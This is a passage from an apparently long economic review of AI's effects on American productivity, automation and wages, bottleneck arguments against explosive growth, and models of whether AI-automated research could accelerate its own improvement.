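Acemoglu's profitability figure is now the most outdated part of his estimate. Even Aghion and Bunel's 22% annual fall in costs now looks slow. Baily and colleagues found that the cost of training a comparable model halved about every eight months through 2024, and Carollo and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. The cost to firms of adapting AI to their own work probably falls more slowly, but a forecast that holds the profitable share at 23% until the 2030s is still hard to defend.

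On one measure, AI use has already passed the level that Acemoglu's inputs imply for the end of his decade-long forecast, which is 4.6% of work. By the second quarter of 2026, American workers were using AI in 6.3% of their working hours, according to the survey by Bick, Blandin and colleagues. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the survey's figure can include an hour in which someone asks a chatbot a question, while Acemoglu's covers work that AI makes 27% cheaper. Korinek and colleagues, who try to count only work that people do with AI, start from 1.4%.

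The saving on each task has probably risen too, but it is uncertain by how much. Korinek and colleagues take their starting gain of 35 to 57% from trials and leading firms. They also mention an estimate from conversations with Claude that implies people finish tasks about five times as fast. Conversations don't show how long users spent checking the answers afterwards, so the lower figures are a safer basis for a forecast.

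Exposure is still the hardest input to estimate. Eloundou and colleagues originally rated it for the models of 2023, and AI can now complete much longer pieces of work, especially in software. Korinek and colleagues count uses that only assist the worker at half weight, and even so, tasks for which people made significant use of Claude already took up about 14% of working time by late 2025. It would be surprising if the limit on exposure were only 20%.

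Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, mainly because AI has become cheaper and more capable. But updating its inputs does not by itself produce a boom, since even the substantial scenario, which assumes much wider use of AI than today, adds only 1.3 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2030.

### American productivity since 2022

American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. It jumped and then fell back during the pandemic, largely because of changes in which businesses were open and how fully they were operating. Syverson estimates, in work for the Economic Innovation Group, that it has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the extra 0.7 points lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than if productivity had kept growing at its 2010s rate.

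The most recent figures are strong but noisy. *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the official annualised growth rate for July to September, which is how much productivity would rise in a year if the quarter's pace continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found growth of only 2.1% over the year to that quarter, so the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6% at an annual rate, close to the pace of the 2010s.

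Revisions are another reason for caution. In August 2026, Newsroom America reported second-quarter productivity growth of 1.4%. By November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). This 0.7-point revision to a single quarter is as large as the rise in trend growth since the 2010s.

AI probably did not start the acceleration. Syverson points out that it began when investment in AI was still small. It also began around the time Americans started many new businesses and changed jobs unusually often, which can raise productivity by moving workers to better firms. AI could still be adding to growth now. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper of November 2026, Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes older than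 generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and persistent effects eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

The economist Alex Imas reads the figures more optimistically, arguing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that a large upward revision to the national data showed signs of gains from AI. But an upward revision shows only that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought. To link that growth to AI, economists have to find out where in the economy it took place.

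### Which industries have gained

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. To test this, Syverson calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then checks whether the change in contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 was larger in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. Adoption was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

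The link between AI use and faster growth could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, which improved sharply while using little AI, makes the link much stronger. Syverson calls this exclusion "thin statistical ice", since a researcher who drops inconvenient cases can find almost any pattern. There is also no obvious reason to exclude retail, which employs millions of people.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The later period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, and the sectors that adopted AI early were already heavy users of software and could easily move to remote work. Software or remote work could have raised their productivity without generative AI.

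In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, written for the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find much the same using more detailed industry data. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national improvement since late 2022. A few industries account for most of the gains. In the terms David and Wright use for the 1920s, growth so far looks more like "mushrooms", concentrated in a few places, than "yeast", which spreads growth evenly across the economy.

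The most striking change is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector has long grown quickly, but its growth has averaged only 7.7% a year since 2010.

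The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average American worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growth six points above its usual rate would add about 0.4 points to national growth, more than half of the rise in trend growth since the 2010s. However, this figure covers only one year, and the sector includes the companies selling AI and computing power. It may be growing because the rest of the economy is buying a lot of AI, which would not show that the buyers have become more productive.

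Bontadini and colleagues see stronger evidence of AI in the national figures. They find that producing and using software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0% annual growth in American labour productivity in 2017–24, and half of the acceleration since 2012–17. But software also contributed half of the growth in the earlier period (0.4 points of 0.8%), so its share of growth did not rise. Much of that software also has nothing to do with AI.

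The American national accounts do not measure AI directly because they have no separate entry for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, industries that use AI produce more with fewer inputs, though an alternative model makes this less certain.

### Building data centres and using AI

Companies can raise GDP by building data centres long before anyone gains from the AI that runs in them. Suppose firms in a $30 trillion economy spend an extra $300 billion on data centres in one year, half of it on imported equipment. If the project uses workers and machines that would otherwise have been idle, GDP rises by $150 billion, or 0.5%. If the firms keep spending at that level the following year, the construction adds nothing more to growth, because it adds to growth only when spending rises.

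Building data centres raises productivity much less than it raises output, because construction also adds to hours worked. Once a data centre opens, it can raise labour productivity by giving workers more capital to work with (capital deepening). Total factor productivity rises when firms use AI to produce more with the same staff and equipment.

Total factor productivity is therefore the better guide to whether AI is helping its users, and its growth has not accelerated. It grew by 0.8% in 2025 according to official figures, about the same as the 0.9% a year that Bontadini and colleagues report for 2017–24. The J-curve may explain part of the weakness, since firms that are training staff and reorganising will look less productive than they are.

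Measured productivity also depends on how statisticians treat price increases. In January 2025, Microsoft began charging $30 more for AI features in an office software subscription that had cost $70. If statisticians treat the increase as payment for a better product, real output rises. If they treat it as inflation, real output stays the same and the benefit doesn't appear in the productivity figures. Bontadini and colleagues doubt that price collectors have worked out how to handle such changes. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and that demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive. The two effects are large enough to have raised overall inflation.

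### What the figures cannot yet distinguish

The statistics fit most easily with the view that AI will follow the course of steam, electricity and computing. Firms have invested heavily, productivity growth is moderately higher for reasons that mostly predate generative AI, and the clearest gains are in a small sector close to the technology. The data show that AI had not transformed the American economy by late 2026, but few of the people who expect faster or larger effects claimed that it would have. McAfee expected transformative effects by the end of the decade, and Davidson's argument depends on AI that can replace most workers.

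The gain expected by now is also too small to see in the statistics. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that AI had raised total factor productivity by only about 0.25 to 0.4% by mid-2026, or about 0.1 points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. If AI instead raised productivity by 35% in all of the 6.3% of working hours in which Americans use it, the total gain would be about 1.1%, or 0.3 points a year. Even that would be hard to detect, because a revision can change a quarter's growth by 0.7 points.

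The scenarios look almost identical in the data so far. In all three, AI can affect the same share of tasks in mid-2026, and people use it for those tasks equally often. The productivity gains differ somewhat at the start, but nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. As Korinek and colleagues point out, today's muted effects could be the start of either the modest scenario or the extreme one.

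By 2030, a large effect from AI should be easier to see in national statistics than a small one. The substantial scenario's 5.4% growth would exceed the fastest year of the dot-com boom (4.7%), and growth of 15.4% would be unmistakable. But if growth were 2.4% instead of 2%, it would be almost impossible to attribute the difference to AI from these statistics, and Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points would be harder still. Economists will need even longer to tell whether AI's boost to growth lasts longer than those from earlier technologies, since past booms continued for a decade or two before they faded.

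## Whether AI can replace labour across the economy

Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, people do about 70% of the economy's work without AI. Davidson's argument for explosive growth requires machines that can do almost all of that work, so that a firm short of workers could build more machines. Whether such machines would push growth far above its historical range depends on what they cost and on how much the economy needs the work they cannot do.

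### Tools and replacements

Most machines, like the laptops in Davidson's example, are tools that still need a person. Many earlier machines replaced people, but only at particular tasks, and the people moved to others. Suppose a furniture workshop has five people sawing and five assembling. If a cheap machine takes over the sawing, all ten can assemble, and output doubles. The machine has taken over half of the original work, but it costs so little that most of the income still goes to the people.

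Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income rose from 65% in 1950 to 67% in 2000, then fell to 58% by 2023. The task figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT decide which tasks machines had taken over.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour measures how easily one can replace the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that most estimates are below 1. In that case, as machines become more plentiful, labour becomes the scarcer input and keeps its share of income. If the elasticity is above 1, machines can drive growth without more workers, and labour's share falls towards zero.

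### An economy run by machines

The simplest model of such an economy has machines doing all the work, including building more machines. Output is then a fixed multiple of the capital stock, and both grow at the same rate:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new capital, and depreciation is the share of existing capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti use ordinary values for the American economy. It invests 20% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital produces $0.40 a year:

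0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.03

Replacing every worker would not produce a boom if the machines and everything they needed cost as much per dollar of output as today's capital. Growth would be 3%, which is close to the current rate.

Now suppose that a robot and its AI cost $40,000, do work worth $100,000 a year, and lose 20% of their value annually. Each dollar of capital produces $2.50:

0.20 × 2.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

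That is just at the threshold of explosive growth. But if each robot also needs $60,000 of buildings and power supply, which wear out at 5% a year, then $100,000 of capital produces $100,000 of output and average depreciation is 11%. Growth then falls to 9%, so cheap AI is not enough for explosive growth if the buildings and power supply it needs stay expensive.

Growth would accelerate if the machines kept improving. Starting from the 3% case, growth would reach 30% after about 50 years if output per unit of capital rose by 3% a year, or after about 15 years if it rose by 10% a year.

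The equation also leaves out the time it takes to turn savings into working machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that delays of a few years would lower growth only slightly. They acknowledge, though, that China's fastest growth in a single year, during one of history's most rapid expansions, was about 15%, half the 30% rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if the economy saved 20% of its output, growth would exceed 30% once a machine as productive as an average American worker cost less than about $15,000. Hardware equivalent to a human brain cost about that much at 2023 prices, assuming AI software was as efficient as the brain. The brain's computing power is very uncertain, however, and an estimate ten times higher would raise the cost to $150,000. If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu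 report, that cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years.

A larger difficulty is that Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation, though they mention that an industrial robot cost about $100,000 in 2015. If a robot at that price raised the total cost of an AI worker from $15,000 to $115,000, their formula would predict explosive growth only if the economy saved more than 80% of its output. A robot that worked day and night might replace several people, and mass production would lower its price, but the $15,000 figure applies only to work done on a computer.

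Land and raw materials might slow growth less than one would expect. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. In a version of their model where land earns 5% of income, technological progress of 1% a year supports annual output growth of about 1.5% today and about 20% once machines do all the work. Resources could slow growth much more if firms could no longer find substitutes for them.

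### What would happen to wages

Workers could earn more even as their share of income fell towards zero. If output rose tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, total pay would double, but it would halve if the share fell to 3%.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots with immigration. If robots have exactly the same abilities as people, wages end up unchanged once investors have supplied enough equipment for the larger workforce. If people remain even slightly better suited to some work, abundant robots make that work more valuable and average wages rise quickly, although workers in some occupations become worse off.

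Wages could also fall. Investors might buy robots instead of the equipment that people use, leaving a construction worker, for example, with fewer cranes and lower output. Machines and people would also compete for land, which would reduce how much an extra worker could add to output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory cannot settle which of these effects would be larger.

High wages would encourage automation. Nobody would buy a machine that does a job for $200,000 a year while people do it for $60,000. If wages grew by 2% a year, the machine would become worth buying after about 60 years, even if it never improved. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect full automation eventually, as long as machines can do all work at some price, but this argument is no reason to expect it soon.

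### The bottleneck objection

Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, doubt that AI will leave no tasks for people. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, they imagine an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI made writing a hundred times faster, they suggest, the economy might only double in size, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

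The arithmetic is simple if the two products are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. With E for essays and B for buildings, each measured as a multiple of its starting level:

total output = 1 ÷ (0.5/E + 0.5/B)

When E is 100 and B is still 1, total output is 1 ÷ 0.505, or 1.98 times its old level. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey. If someone drives half the route a hundred times faster and the other half at the old speed, the trip takes a little over half the original time.

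Now let AI multiply the output of 90% of the economy by 100 while the other 10% stays the same:

1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/1) = 9.2

Total output rises about ninefold. It could never rise more than tenfold, even if the automated 90% became unlimited.

The economist Tyler Cowen applies the idea to existing institutions in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He argues that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of drug development would depend on how quickly the regulator approved them. Parts of the economy that are slow to use AI, such as government and the industries it subsidises, would also become a larger share of the whole. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and says this estimate does not come from pessimism about the technology.

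Charles Jones of Stanford calls such constraints weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. They estimate that making all cognitive work free and unlimited would raise GDP by a little under 20%, taking such work to be a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's work.

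### How tight the bottlenecks would be

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks would limit growth but think the gains could still be enormous. One reason is that workers would move from automated tasks to the rest. If machines took over 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% could have ten times as many workers. The table gives total output as a multiple of its starting level, with an elasticity of 0.5 throughout.

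| Share of tasks automated | Automated output rises 100-fold | Automated output rises without limit | Without limit, and workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti estimate a gain of a little under 20% for cognitive work, holding everything else fixed. If the displaced half of the workforce moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. The true gain is probably between the two, because an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician or a nurse.

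The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters even more. If workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of tasks without limit raises output 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only about 27-fold at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu prefer values between 0.45 and 0.87, from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that such studies overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms respond to a shortage of workers partly by automating more tasks. That is a good reason to use a lower value, but nobody has measured this elasticity in an economy that AI has largely automated.

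Some work might stay with people because customers prefer it. Ramani and Wang expect a growing "human premium" on such services, and Korinek suggests childcare, sport and religious services as examples. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even if this preference protected a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only one third, output could still rise eightfold. They also doubt that regulation could hold back such large gains everywhere. England banned the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad until the ban's repeal in the 1840s.

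The annual growth these multiples imply depends on how long the change takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years is growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it is less than 10%. The supply of machines would also take time to expand. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers. If that number kept doubling every ten months, it would match the American workforce of 165 million in about three and a half years, not counting robots.

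### When the last bottleneck goes

Growth could stay ordinary for a long time and then rise sharply, because automating a task raises output by a larger percentage when fewer tasks are left. Suppose machines take over 1% of the economy's original tasks each year, output of those tasks becomes unlimited, and workers move to the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, growth begins at 2% a year. It reaches about 4% when half the tasks have been automated and 23% when a tenth are left. Output quadruples in the year that the remaining share falls from 2% to 1%.

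If machines instead take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, growth stays at 2% permanently, as in the model Clancy uses. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year since 1950, and slightly less since 2000, which looks more like this second pattern. For growth to take off, AI would have to break that pattern and take over all the remaining tasks.

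Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities in a model where automation also speeds up research. If the past pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model is no longer realistic. But if people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

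Outside the simulations, automating the last task would produce the machine-run economy described above, not infinite output. Growth would then depend on the saving rate and the cost of machines, and could still be 3% if robots were expensive.

Some critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to their views on weak links. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), supports this explanation. It found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve.

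Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives in time. They think any estimate below 20% is unreasonably low, while Clancy gives 10 to 20% for a similar question. The bottleneck calculations show why the share of work AI can complete matters more than how well it does any one task, but they don't settle how likely explosive growth is.

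### Whole projects and whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct public test of whether AI can replace a worker on a complete project. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score is more than a year old, and AI has been improving quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite an analysis by the research organisation METR that found the length of the tasks AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, that length would have quadrupled in the fourteen months after the index appeared.

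A high score on the index would not mean AI could do the same share of jobs. Freelance projects have a clear brief and a finished product, whereas an employee also has to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for the result over months. A client who gave 100 projects to an AI agent would also have to check all of them to find the ones that were not good enough.

Checking AI's work may be one of the last tasks to be automated. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if developers cannot stop models from inventing facts, people will have to review the models' work wherever accuracy matters. They concede that such problems could leave a quarter of all tasks with people, and that this might prevent explosive growth if the elasticity were as low as one third. The eightfold rise in output would then have to happen within about eight years to count as explosive.

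A new employee also learns a job from far fewer examples than an AI system needs. Trammell and Korinek suggest the gap may be about ten-thousandfold, and cite a review that found the data needed to train a given ability had roughly halved each year. If that continued, AI would learn as efficiently as people in about 13 years.

AI has progressed more unevenly in physical work. In about 2023, Ramani and Wang gave driverless cars as an example of repeated failure. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by its own analyses they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

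Waymo's record shows that a machine can replace a person at a skilled physical task in places its developer has chosen. It does not measure how well machines cope with unfamiliar surroundings or handle objects. A delivery driver also has to carry parcels to the door, and nursing, repairs and most building work need abilities that a car does not have. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classrooms for at least several decades.

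If AI were replacing labour across the economy, growth and capital's share of national income should both be rising. Trammell and Korinek updated earlier work by William Nordhaus to 2025 and found no rise in growth and at most a modest increase in capital's share, which other causes could easily explain. Almost all of the fall in labour's share of American business income after 2000 came before ChatGPT. These indicators would respond late, though, because a model that can do a worker's job affects national income only once firms use it for that work.

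## Whether AI can speed up research and its own improvement

An AI that replaced AI researchers could design a better AI, which could then design a better one still, whereas one that replaced every accountant would not advance AI itself. Narayanan now treats this recursive self-improvement as an exception to the "normal technology" view. It is the other main reason for thinking that AI falls outside the class of steam, electricity and computing.

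Earlier technologies also contributed to their own spread or improvement. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips. But people still did the inventing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could do more of the work on its next generation than earlier technologies did on theirs.

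Design software that instantly did half the work of designing a chip could at most double the designers' speed, as in the model Clancy uses. If AI did all the research work, each doubling of the number of AI systems doing it would double the research effort.

Chan and colleagues, who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

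### The research equation

Whether so many researchers would keep speeding progress up depends on how fast discoveries get harder. Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time, and is low if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves.

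Growth slows as technology advances unless a country keeps adding researchers. The steady rate of technological growth equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ ÷ β, a ratio economists call the returns to research effort. With returns of 0.5, research effort has to grow by 2% a year to support technological growth of 1% a year.

AI changes the equation because the technology can supply the effort. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in step with the level of technology, and the equation becomes:

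growth rate of technology = constant × (level of technology)^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means the returns are above 1. If λ is smaller, each improvement adds less research than the next one requires, and growth slows.

Chan and colleagues work through a case above the line, where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives returns of about 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The table compares their case with one below the line, where λ is 0.83 and β is 1.

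| | Returns of 0.83 | Returns of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.2 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 11.6 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine doublings | 5.7 years | 1.4 years |

In the faster case, progress after nine doublings is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the slower case, AI software still becomes about 500 times more efficient in under six years. Returns below 1 rule out endless acceleration but still allow a great deal of progress.

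Both cases assume a fixed stock of chips. If the stock grew by 10% a year, progress in the slower case would level off at about 60% a year instead of fading away. In the faster case, the equation eventually gives infinite progress, which is impossible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore assumes that returns fall as software approaches the limits of what chips can do, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

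### Estimates of the returns

For the economy as a whole, returns seem to be far below 1. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied fields including computer chips, farming and medicine in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that steady progress had required more and more researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes their estimate for the United States as about 0.32 and gets 0.25 when it repeats the estimate. At 0.32, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by only about 25%.

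Software is the more relevant case for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, has its best data on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change to measure how much stronger it makes the program. The researchers converted the gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure research effort. They estimate returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.1.

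Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but not clearly above 1 in any of them. For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of progress to compare with the number of people publishing papers.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended this work to language models. Their central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, and Chan and colleagues' faster case uses averages from them. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% range entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21).

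Counting papers is a poor way to measure the effort behind language models. Much of the work takes place inside companies, and some of the ideas come from other fields. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth since late 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. They gave computing a weight of 0.67 because it takes roughly that share of the research budget. In continuously compounded rates, the calculation is:

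returns = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = about 0.96

This figure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true returns are higher.

A larger correction lowers the estimates. AI systems doing research need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on, and in a software-only feedback loop the number of chips for experiments would not grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if research labour accounts for only a third of the input, all their estimates should fall by about two thirds.

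| Research studied | Measure of effort | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | Spending on research | 0.25–0.32 |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Three areas of AI | Published papers | 1.2–1.9 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 |
| AI, with computing for experiments held fixed | The two measures above | 0.3–0.6 |

Whether software alone could set off an explosion therefore depends less on the historical estimates than on how much research can be done without more chips. The returns to software research alone might well be above 1 if AI researchers could get by with the experiments that today's chips allow. Otherwise, the historical estimates for AI are too high, and these returns are probably below 1.

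### Adding chips and money to the feedback

Davidson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper included a simulation that reached infinite growth within six years, model several research sectors instead of software alone. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of discovery.

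Feedback loops that would each die out alone can therefore produce growing gains together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 10% increase in research effort eventually makes AI software 8% more efficient. The same chips can then do 8% more research, which brings a further 6.4% gain, and later gains keep shrinking. Now suppose that the original 10% increase also makes chips 3% cheaper. The next increase in research is then about 11% instead of 8%, and each later increase is larger still.

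Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent an explosion if automation spread to them fast enough. They fitted their simulation, which they describe as simple, to recent trends, some of which are extremely fast. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, notes that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The six-year figure rests on the assumption that relationships observed over that period would still hold if research moved many times faster.

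The paper gives the strongest argument against treating a low estimate for software as decisive. But the chip loop is slow because companies need years to build factories, and the simulation starts from fully automated software research, which no laboratory has achieved.

### Computing power, time and the remaining tasks

Critics of the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement argue that new ideas have to be tested on expensive computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software explosion requires that research labour be a good substitute for computing power and that improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The data are too thin to establish whether labour is a good substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in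 proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion.

The usual reply is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. They already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But researchers can see the value of some ideas only at full size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

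Even with unlimited chips, researchers would still have to wait for results. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers often have to see one result before planning the next experiment. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and try again.

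The standard equation allows any rate of progress, given enough researchers. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises with better tools such as simulators and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises slower still, automation speeds up progress, but the pace then levels off. No one has measured which of these cases applies to AI.

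Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. AI agents can shorten it too, because they can share code and results without years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this and still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, so the disagreement is mostly about timing.

People might also keep some of the research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research that could take place if AI did a given share of tasks and computing were unlimited:

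maximum research effort = human effort × (1 − share automated)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and people still do a tenth of the tasks, research effort can rise at most 100-fold, the same limit as for production. Reaching that maximum also requires cheaper AI, because otherwise there would not be enough AI researchers. The paper compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour.

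Ho and Whitfill think experiments would do more to settle these questions than further theory. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each group discovered. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

### Where scientists get stuck

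Outside AI, many ideas have to be tested in the physical world. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

But nearly half of the scientists surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. They also spent a lot of time checking AI's output and reported a shift towards safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up computation and analysis, physical experiments and checking become the bottleneck. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall's report on the survey for Scientific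 American, also notes that AI helps less in the laboratory.

The research equation gives a rough estimate of how much saving seven hours a week would raise productivity. A scientist who does 40 hours' work in 33 has raised their research effort by about 21%. If every researcher in the economy did so and the returns were 0.32, productivity would eventually be about 6% higher. Spread over twenty years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, after which the boost to growth would end. To raise productivity further, AI would have to keep increasing research effort. The calculation also assumes that every saved hour is equally useful, which is doubtful given the growing backlogs.

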